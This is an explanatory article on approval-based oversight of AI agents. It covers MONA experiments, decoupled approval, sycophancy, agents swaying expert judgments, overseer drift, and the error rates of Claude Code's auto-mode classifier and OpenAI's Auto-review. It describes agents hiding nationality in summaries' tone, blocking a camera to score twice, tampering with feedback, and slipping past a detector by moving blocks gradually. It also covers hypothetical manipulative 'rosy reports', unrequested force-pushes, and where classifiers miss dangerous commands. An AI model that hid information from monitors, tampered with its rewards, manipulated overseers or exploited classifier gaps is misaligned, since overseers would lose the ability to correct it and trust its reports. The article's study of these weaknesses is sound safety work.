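In both the test-writing and loan experiments, described in the first section, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited an earlier step and MONA did not. In the loan experiment, the researchers also changed only the applicants' nationality. The ordinary agent's decisions then became much worse, while the MONA agent's were unaffected. One pair of summaries described a Welsh and an English teacher with identical finances. The ordinary agent called the Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio "very low" and wrote that the English applicant's tiny surplus needed careful consideration. An overseer who read only one of the summaries could easily approve it.

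The researchers once accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so they were rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to pass hidden information between steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them to hide it.

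The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored with both. An agent that optimised a single step, guided by an accurate estimate of each action's future value, pushed in only one.

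The researchers then added random noise to those estimates. With noisier estimates, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task at all, which brought it closer to the planning horizons at which it blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, it did the task properly at some planning horizon. MONA can therefore be relaxed to optimise over the next few steps instead of one, but this allows exploits that fit within those steps.

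#### Where the approval comes from

The benefit depends on not basing approval on an action's real results. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive but still fairly safe method, the overseer judges how useful an action would be if the agent carried on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second method to be the right choice in many cases.

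Delegating the prediction is riskier. If the overseer ran a prediction market on the loan decisions, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Simulating what happens next is riskier still, and using the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. An office developer who trains the approval model on refunds and complaints would also be moving toward ordinary reinforcement learning.

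Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately. For the office agent, one email is probably fine, but "reorganise this client's account" could include a complete exploit that the overseer approves all at once. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could usually notice and fix. They regard it as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't follow.

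### When the approval signal is itself learned

In the Camera Dropbox experiment, the approval came from a known good policy, sometimes with noise added. A developer with an approval model has only an estimate of approval, fitted to examples. Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with a learned one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples sampled from runs of the game. One predicted the chance that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other the chance that it was exploiting the camera. An action's approval was the first prediction minus the second. In some versions he calibrated the predictions on separate data. The best learned version used 512 examples and one-step optimisation. The other two rows come from Farquhar and colleagues' released results.

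| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never exploited the camera, but it also usually failed at the task. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than scoring once, so an agent this incompetent had little opportunity to cheat. Heath makes the same point and doesn't claim the learned approval was safe.

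The experiment was also very small. The game takes place on a four-by-four grid, and most versions ran only once. Heath trained each agent for 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The classifiers learned from simulated games, so no person's judgment was involved. Over-optimisation appears only after a lot of optimisation, so with more training the agent might have found actions that the classifiers overrated, or it might have learned the intended behaviour.

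## When the overseer's own judgments are mistaken, influenced or changing

In most of the over-optimisation experiments, a gold model stood in for the overseer, and its judgments were right by definition. Real overseers make mistakes, and an approval model that predicts their answers perfectly will repeat those mistakes. The agent can also change what the overseer thinks, and the overseer's standards can change for unrelated reasons.

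### An overseer who lacks information

Suppose 5% of the invoices from new suppliers are fraudulent. The office overseer spends thirty seconds on each invoice and notices one fraud in five, so they reject 1% of the invoices. With ten minutes and a phone call to the supplier for each one, they would reject the full 5%. Their considered approval is therefore lower than the approval they report.

The approval model learns the 1%. More generally, if A is the overseer's considered rating and b is their systematic error, the reported rating is

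R(s, a) = A(s, a) + b(s, a) + noise

More labels average out the noise, and the model's prediction converges to A + b. The standard error of the estimated rejection rate for these invoices falls from about 1 percentage point after 100 judgments to about 0.1 points after 10,000, so the developer becomes much more certain of a figure that is five times too low. The model would also pass a calibration test, because the overseer makes the same mistake on the test judgments.

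The problem is even worse if the model's input includes information the overseer doesn't have. Suppose the input includes the bank account each supplier used before, but the overseer's screen shows only the invoice. The overseer approves most invoices with a changed account number, so the model learns to ignore the change, even though it is the evidence needed to catch the fraud.

The cheapest way to improve the overseer's judgments is to show the old account number on the overseer's screen, which might make thirty seconds enough. The developer can also pay for some slower judgments to measure b. If the overseer spends ten minutes on each of 400 invoices, the developer can estimate the four-point gap with a standard error of about one point, but this takes 67 hours and finds only the errors that the overseer would correct when given ten minutes.

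### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a common error that approval models inherit from people. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) defines it as AI assistants tailoring their responses to what they predict the user wants to hear, which makes the responses less accurate. The obvious form is excessive agreement. In a subtler form, the assistant adopts the user's way of looking at a question and plays down inconvenient evidence.

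Suppose the office overseer already believes that Supplier X is the firm's best. When they compare an accurate summary of X's record with one that flatters this belief, and have no time to check either, they pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model accurately describes this preference with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the flattering summary. But an agent that always sends the higher-scoring summary will send the flattering one every time, even though the overseer chose it only 60% of the time.

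This differs from over-optimisation because the overseer's reported approval actually rises. An audit using the same quick verdicts would not detect the problem, and more comparisons would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4o as a recent case in which updates based on preference data made a model agree with users excessively, and over-corrections followed once people recognised the problem. Zhang et al. attribute this to training on preferences from a single point in time. That may be part of the explanation, but if users like agreement, their newer preferences will favour it too.

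Training on approval also rewards an agent for being convincing, whether or not it is right. In five experiments with 3,132 people, described in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi asked hard questions and let people answer that they didn't know. People gave that answer far less often when they saw AI hints, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without hints, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only slightly. If overseers behave the same way, they will rarely press a "can't tell" button when the agent has supplied an argument, and the developer will record their approval as a real judgment.

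Choosing an expert overseer may not solve this problem. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled detected significantly fewer difficult cancers when they used an automated aid, although six readers are too few to provide strong evidence.

### Judging plans by the overseer as they are now

A sycophantic agent exploits the overseer's existing beliefs, but an agent could also try to change them. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski starts with a simpler problem: an agent such as AIXI has a reason to take control of whatever supplies its reward. He calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". It goes away if the agent evaluates plans with its current scoring function, because a plan to rewrite that function to give higher scores usually scores badly under the current one.

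In the hard version, a person supplies the scores. The approval-directed agent uses the same solution by having the current overseer judge the plan.

For example, the office agent could spend a month writing rosy reports so that the overseer stops checking its work. The overseer would rate this plan 0.1 today but 1 next month, and would rate honest reporting 0.7 at either time. The agent would therefore write rosy reports if it maximised next month's rating, but honest ones if it maximised today's.

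Steven Byrnes, who defended approval-directed agents in a 2026 blog post, thinks human pride works the same way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he won't trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, even if he is sure the trick would work. As soon as Alex thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes takes this as a sign that such an arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence. He admits that some people in Alex's position would cheat anyway, and he doesn't claim to have a design for an AI.

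Byrnes discusses two objections that he credits to Demski. One is that a learned model of the overseer can judge actions differently from the real overseer. If the office model was trained without any examples of rosy reports marked as manipulation, it may score the plan 0.8 instead of 0.1. The agent then writes the rosy reports, even though the real overseer would have objected.

The other objection is that the substitute may not understand the plan, as with the AI that invents new nanotechnology. The office agent's plans are much easier to follow, but their effects on the overseer may not be. For example, a plan to move the week's failures to an appendix is simple, but it takes some thought to see that the overseer will stop reading about them.

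A commenter on the post raised the further problem that nothing corrects imagined approval when it diverges from what is actually good. Alex might admire a cartoon character, who can't tell him that he has misunderstood. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work, not proposing a plan. He did say that they develop from a lifetime of other people's approval, so some feedback helps form them, but that feedback may not apply to the case at hand.

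For the office agent, this feedback comes from the overseer's answers to queries, which only correct the model towards what the overseer says. If the overseer has come to trust the rosy reports, each retraining moves the model closer to the manipulated view. The argument about the current overseer therefore applies only to the agent's choices between one retraining and the next, and the developer still has to protect the labels from manipulation.

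### Decoupled approval

One way to protect the labels is to ask the overseer about an action other than the one the agent took. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) develops this method for agents whose actions can corrupt their feedback.

1. In situation s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
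2. It draws a second action k from the same policy, independently of the first, and sends k to the overseer as the query.
3. The overseer rates k. If a corrupted the feedback, the agent receives a distorted rating.
4. The algorithm makes k more or less likely according to that rating. It doesn't use the rating to adjust a.

Suppose the office agent writes an honest report half the time and tampers with the ratings database the other half. The overseer's true rating is 1 for the report and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating.

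| Action | Rating if the agent asks about what it did | Average rating with decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Write an honest report | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper with the ratings | 10 | 5 |

With decoupling, the overseer gives half the ratings of each action just after the agent has tampered, so both averages rise by 5. The honest report's average is still 1 higher, which is the true difference.

The same holds for any policy. Write δ(s, k) for the true rating and c for the corruption. The update is

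change in θ = α (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

Because a and k are independent, the corruption contributes the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s), and the second average is always zero. Intuitively, adding the same bonus to every action favours none of them. The corruption still adds noise, so in the example it would take about 200 ratings of each action for the true difference of 1 to stand out.

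#### The experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its rating by pushing a block. In the main task, the best strategy was to gather the small apples and then unlock a room containing a large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

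| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

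A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, as in the formula above, while Q-learning estimates a value for each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupling with the policy gradient also produced a figure of 6%.

Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time, which by itself cut tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. Those agents didn't go looking for the blocks, but they threw one if they came across it on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

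Training can teach an agent to get past its evaluator, as happened with the tampering detector. When the researchers tried the detector on another ordinary agent, it fired in 98% of episodes and never missed an episode with tampering. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval needed no detector because the approval signal took no account of tampering.

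Each figure averages just two training runs, and the overseer was a neural network trained on the true rewards. The experiments therefore show that decoupling can work with a reliable overseer over about 100 million steps, but they don't test it with human overseers.

How much the agent tampers also depends on the details of the algorithm. The Q-learning version needs a correction for asking about some actions more often than others, and without it tampering rose from 12% to 19%. Uesato and colleagues also found a case where the uncorrected version settles on tampering even though the feedback is the same. So even if an argument like Demski's is right about what the overseer's ratings reward, training may produce something else.

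#### What decoupling assumes

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't work like this, and that no method can learn if corruption is completely arbitrary.

Suppose that tampering adds 10 only to the rating of tampering itself. If the agent tampers with probability p, its queries about tampering get an average rating of 10p, while its queries about honest reports get 1. Tampering gets the higher average rating when p is above 10%, so decoupled training would reinforce tampering in an agent that already does it more often than that and discourage it in an agent that does it less.

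Influence on a person usually changes how they rate some actions but not others. A memo praising Supplier X makes the overseer rate orders from X more highly, but doesn't change how they rate calendar entries. Decoupling is therefore better suited to an agent that could interfere with the rating software than to one that could persuade its overseer.

The proof also assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate, including about long-term consequences, so decoupling does nothing about the fraudulent invoices.

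### Experts who adopt the agent's view

Even an honest agent can persuade experts to change their judgments. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial from October 2026, which Anthropic summarises in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty specialists in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). They then had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

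For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, participants who had already stated a preference before hearing the agent's switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed.

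Participants rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. In another experiment that The Transmitter also describes, estate agents relied on false list prices as heavily as students did and largely denied it. Asking overseers whether the agent has influenced them is therefore unreliable.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the programme. This difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a small weakness compared with the size of the effect on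 decisions about method, which was 72 percentage points.

Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that the participants made mistakes. It also doesn't show that experts work better alone. Eleven others chose to work without an AI, and six of them made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The eleven had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak.

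Going by the trial, if every version of the agent argues for yield per hectare, roughly 86% of the experts' choices will favour it. An approval model will learn this as the experts' preference, and training will make the agent argue for it more. Collecting more labels in the same way will only confirm the figure. If the agent argued for each option half the time, the developer would see that the experts' choices followed its argument and could conclude that they had no strong preference. Asking the overseer before the agent says anything is easier, but the answer may be less informed.

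### Standards that change over time

An overseer's standards can change without any influence from the agent. Someone who has read twenty payment reminders may notice that some lack an invoice number and start rejecting those. The first twenty labels then reflect a standard the overseer no longer holds. The dog trainers studied by MacGlashan and colleagues likewise judged the same step differently depending on what their dog had done before.

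Zhang and colleagues measured how stable experts' judgments are by having 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but participants weren't told it would be repeated.

The ratings of that idea were only moderately consistent between rounds, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. An individual's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that they had changed their mind. But the relative importance participants gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed stable.

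The researchers also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. Any improvement in the ratings disappeared once they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's ratings. This suggests that a rise in approval should be checked against a fixed example before it is trusted. The fitting may still have produced a modest improvement, because the correction relies on one idea per person and has a standard error of about 0.28 points.

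When the overseer's standards change, an approval model learns a mixture of the old and new standards. More labels help in this case if they are recent.

### Telling a changed overseer from a worse model

Suppose the office gate disagreed with the overseer on 2% of sampled actions in the first half of the year and 6% in July. The developer has saved the earlier proposals, with their context and both verdicts, and can use them to find out why disagreement rose.

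- The overseer judges a sample of the old proposals again, without seeing their earlier answers. If the answers have shifted, the overseer's standards have changed.
- The developer runs the current model on the same proposals. If it now disagrees with the overseer where the old version agreed, and the overseer's answers haven't shifted, retraining has made the model worse.
- If neither set of verdicts has shifted, the agent is probably taking new kinds of action that the model handles badly.

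When an overseer judges the same actions again, some answers will change just because people are inconsistent. But if the overseer's standards haven't changed, about as many actions should move from approval to rejection as from rejection to approval. The developer can check this by counting the changes in each direction.

The overseer made 18,000 judgments in those six months and rejected 180 actions. They now spend 100 minutes judging 100 of the rejected actions and 100 of the approved ones again. They approve 25 of the actions they had rejected and reject 5 of those they had approved. On these figures they have become much stricter, even though most of the changes in the sample were from rejection to approval. The 25 represent a quarter of the 180 rejections, or 45 actions, while the 5 represent 5% of the 17,820 approvals, or 891 actions. The overseer would therefore now reject about 1,026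 of the 18,000 actions, or 5.7% instead of 1%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

If the overseer is stricter about everything, the model needs only a small correction. A rise in the rejection rate from 1% to 5.7% multiplies the odds of rejection by about six. The developer can account for this by adding a constant to the model's raw output, which would turn a predicted 10% chance of disapproval into 40%. The stable priorities in the Duke study suggest that this will sometimes be enough. If the new rejections are mostly of emails to suppliers, the overseer has probably changed a criterion, and the model needs new labels for those emails or a written rule.

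Asking again doesn't reveal why the overseer's answers changed. The overseer may have learned something, or the agent may have persuaded them. The developer could show the same proposals to a second person who knows the business but hasn't worked with the agent. If that person agrees with the old answers, the developer should investigate the change before training on the new ones.

### Old labels and new ones

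When the overseer's standards change, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the old labels. Suppose the overseer used to reject 10% of emails to new suppliers, and the developer has 200 judgments from before the change and 20 from after it. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in estimating the new rejection rate, in percentage points.

| Weight on each old label | If the new rate is 15% | If the new rate is 30% |
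|---|---|---|
| Same as a new label | 5.0 | 18.3 |
| One-tenth of a new label | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Zero | 8.0 | 10.2 |

If the overseer's judgments change only slightly, discarding the old labels does more harm than good, because the remaining 20 judgments are too few to rely on. The old labels are worse than nothing after a big change. Giving them a weight of one-tenth is a reasonable compromise if the developer doesn't know how big the change was.

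A common way to set the weights is to halve them at regular intervals. With a half-life of one month, an eight-month-old label counts 1/256 as much as a new one. This is fine for judgments about the tone of emails but dangerous for judgments about rare disasters. If the overseer's only rejection of leaking a contract is eight months old, that label will have almost no effect on the model. The overseer can keep such labels up to date by judging old rejections again, which takes fifteen minutes for each month's 30 or so rejections.

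### Overseers who differ

Approval can also shift when nobody changes their mind. Suppose two people share the overseer's job, and one rejects 1% of actions and the other 3%. If the stricter one goes from handling 20% of the queries to 80%, the overall rejection rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%. This looks like drift unless the developer has recorded who gave each answer.

The problem is bigger when one approval model serves many users. Suppose an agent sends replies to customers without asking its user first, and half the users approve 90% of these replies while the other half approve 10%. If the model's input doesn't identify the user, it will predict about a 50% chance of approval for each reply. More labels bring the prediction closer to 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points for both groups.

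If the model is also given the user's identity, a few answers change its predictions substantially. The predicted probability of approval starts at 50% for a new user, then falls to 18% after one "no" and 11% after a second. It falls this quickly because the other users' answers have already revealed two groups. A user with unusual tastes would have to answer many more queries.

When an action affects two users, knowing each user's preferences doesn't settle what to do. For example, if the agent moves a meeting and one person approves while the other objects, the firm has to decide whose approval counts.

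## Approval models in coding agents, measured against human approvers

Claude Code's auto mode uses one classifier to check actions for a very large number of users. It follows written rules and doesn't learn from each user's clicks. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026, and in August compared it with 1,053 people, the kind of approver it replaces, on the same dangerous commands.

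### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes.

1. **The user's own rules.** Users can allow or forbid particular commands, or require a prompt for them. With a few exceptions, these rules decide the matter before the classifier runs.
2. **Low-risk actions.** The agent can read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without a check. Version control keeps the old versions, so the user can undo a bad edit.
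3. **Everything else.** The classifier checks shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without auto mode, many users would therefore have had no review at all.

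### A policy in plain English

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* lists the policy's four levels in order of precedence. Hard blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside the company, apply regardless of what the user wants. Soft blocks cover destructive actions that a user might reasonably ask for. Written exceptions and explicit user requests can both override a soft block.

A firm adds its own rules as ordinary sentences, for example that deploying to a test system is fine because the system resets every night. Users can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit until the user lifts it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

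### What the classifier reads

The classifier's input contains the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it read. Removing the explanations stops the agent from arguing for a bad action, and the October trial with causal-inference specialists gives good reason to keep such arguments from an approver. Removing the file and web contents keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted there.

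Anthropic tried two other inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and file contents made it worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest disapprovals but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier lacks some facts it needs. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Later versions of Claude Code supply some of these facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, for example, the program checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. If the agent tries to delete a whole folder using a shorthand name that the classifier can't trace, the classifier blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out its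 full path.

### Two stages and the trade between them

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same input again with instructions to reason carefully, and the second verdict is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

| March 2026 test | First stage alone | Both stages |
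|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed disapprovals on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. Over 10,000 harmless actions, it prevents about 810 false blocks. If ten dangerous actions came with those 10,000, it would let through about one more of the ten. It is therefore worth having if a missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 false blocks. After a false block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, so the second stage is worthwhile for most programming, but not if the missed action wipes a company's live database.

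The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those. The figures also come from an older classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6, whereas the default is now Sonnet 5.

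The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But even with a false-block rate as low as 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if a typical session contained about 26 checked actions.

### Spotting the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

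Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared program). The agent attempts to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of those changes and can destroy a colleague's work. The classifier detects the force-push but counts the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that approval as permission for the next one too.

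The classifier doesn't reliably apply the written rule, though the rule is clear enough. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

This is arguably the hardest part of predicting approval. A general list of risky commands can show that force-pushing may destroy work, but whether this user would accept it depends on what they meant by "clean up". A model fitted to one user's history might learn what they mean, if they had refused enough commands. Hard blocks make this prediction unnecessary, because a user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

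### When the user gets a question

After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. In sessions with no user present, the March version stopped the program at this point. According to Anthropic, the blocked action now doesn't run and the agent continues.

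At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. A session that reaches that limit much sooner probably has a more specific problem. Anthropic's manual suggests that the classifier usually lacks information about the user's systems.

Under this arrangement, users get questions mainly about actions the classifier has blocked, so without some random queries their answers can't reveal missed disapprovals.

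### One dangerous command among the routine ones

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment, approving or refusing the agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

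The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

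Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were hard for people to catch too. Adding a reviewer as inattentive as the testers behind the classifier would stop almost no additional commands.

Approval fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

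### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. One explanation is that people read the plans but approve prompts without reading them.

That is probably part of it, but rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. Most prompts are for harmless commands that should be approved. A user who rejects a plan picks "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many of the 39% may be requests for improvements. The tester study is better evidence of inattention because every substituted command should have been rejected.

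Reviewing plans still looks like a better use of an overseer's time than reviewing individual commands, partly because one plan covers many commands. Also, by the entropy formula, an answer that is "no" 39% of the time can carry about five times as much information as one that is "no" 3% of the time. But approving a plan doesn't determine how the agent carries it out. For example, a plan to tidy up a pull request may not mention a force-push.

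### What a model would learn from these clicks

If a developer trained a model on the testers' answers and it predicted every tester perfectly, it would approve 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. It would be far worse than the classifier at stopping them.

A more realistic model can't predict which tester will be paying attention, so it would give each of these commands about an 86% chance of approval. A gate that allows anything above 50% would then allow all of them.

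Weighing the harm of errors helps a little. With an 86.4% chance of approval, the gate should block a command if a missed disapproval does more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a false block. But users reject 3% of prompts in general. If the model gave routine commands a 3% chance of disapproval, the gate would start blocking those as well once the ratio passed 32. And if the labels came from testers who had already answered 50 prompts, the rejection rate for dangerous commands would be 5%, barely different from the rate for routine ones. (The 3% comes from real users and the 5% from testers, so this is only a rough comparison.)

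As with the fraudulent invoices, more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The written policy does better because people had time to think when they wrote the rules, so the rules are closer to considered approval than a click in the middle of a task.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran or paid for these tests, and the results favour a product it sells. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reports the same figures and adds no tests of its own.

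The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at risk may read a command more carefully than a person paid to work in a throwaway environment. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure therefore shows how badly routine review can fail, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often users catch dangerous commands in their own work, and it is even less reliable for careful users. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

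The substituted commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous. Nobody has reported how well the testers would have done on the 52 real cases, where the harm often depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the tester study, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

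The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto mode sessions were flagged, the same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode ones. Without the share of sessions flagged in each mode, nobody can tell which mode led to more harm overall.

Anthropic also commissioned attacks on auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent. Auto mode did better, but OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

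#### The remaining 11%

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

His objection carries more weight the longer an agent runs. If each dangerous command has an 11% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of six gets through is just over 50%. Auto mode is meant for long, unattended work, so an agent may attempt more dangerous commands than it would under manual review. At the rates in the tester study, auto mode would lose its advantage if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many.

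That is a lot, so the classifier probably still does better than a distracted user. Willison's remedy deals with a different part of the problem. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if the classifier misses the command. For the most harmful actions, a firm should limit the agent's access first and use the classifier for those the agent can still take.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

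OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. It normally runs inside one that restricts which files it can change and its access to the network. When Codex needs permission to act outside the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. As in Claude Code, that agent follows a written policy that a firm can edit.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how automatic review worked inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

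OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually reads the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where the name "job abc123" came from, but it is also more exposed to the agent's arguments. Anthropic found that this extra material made its classifier worse, but that result may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and instructions.

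Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer takes that approval into account, but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

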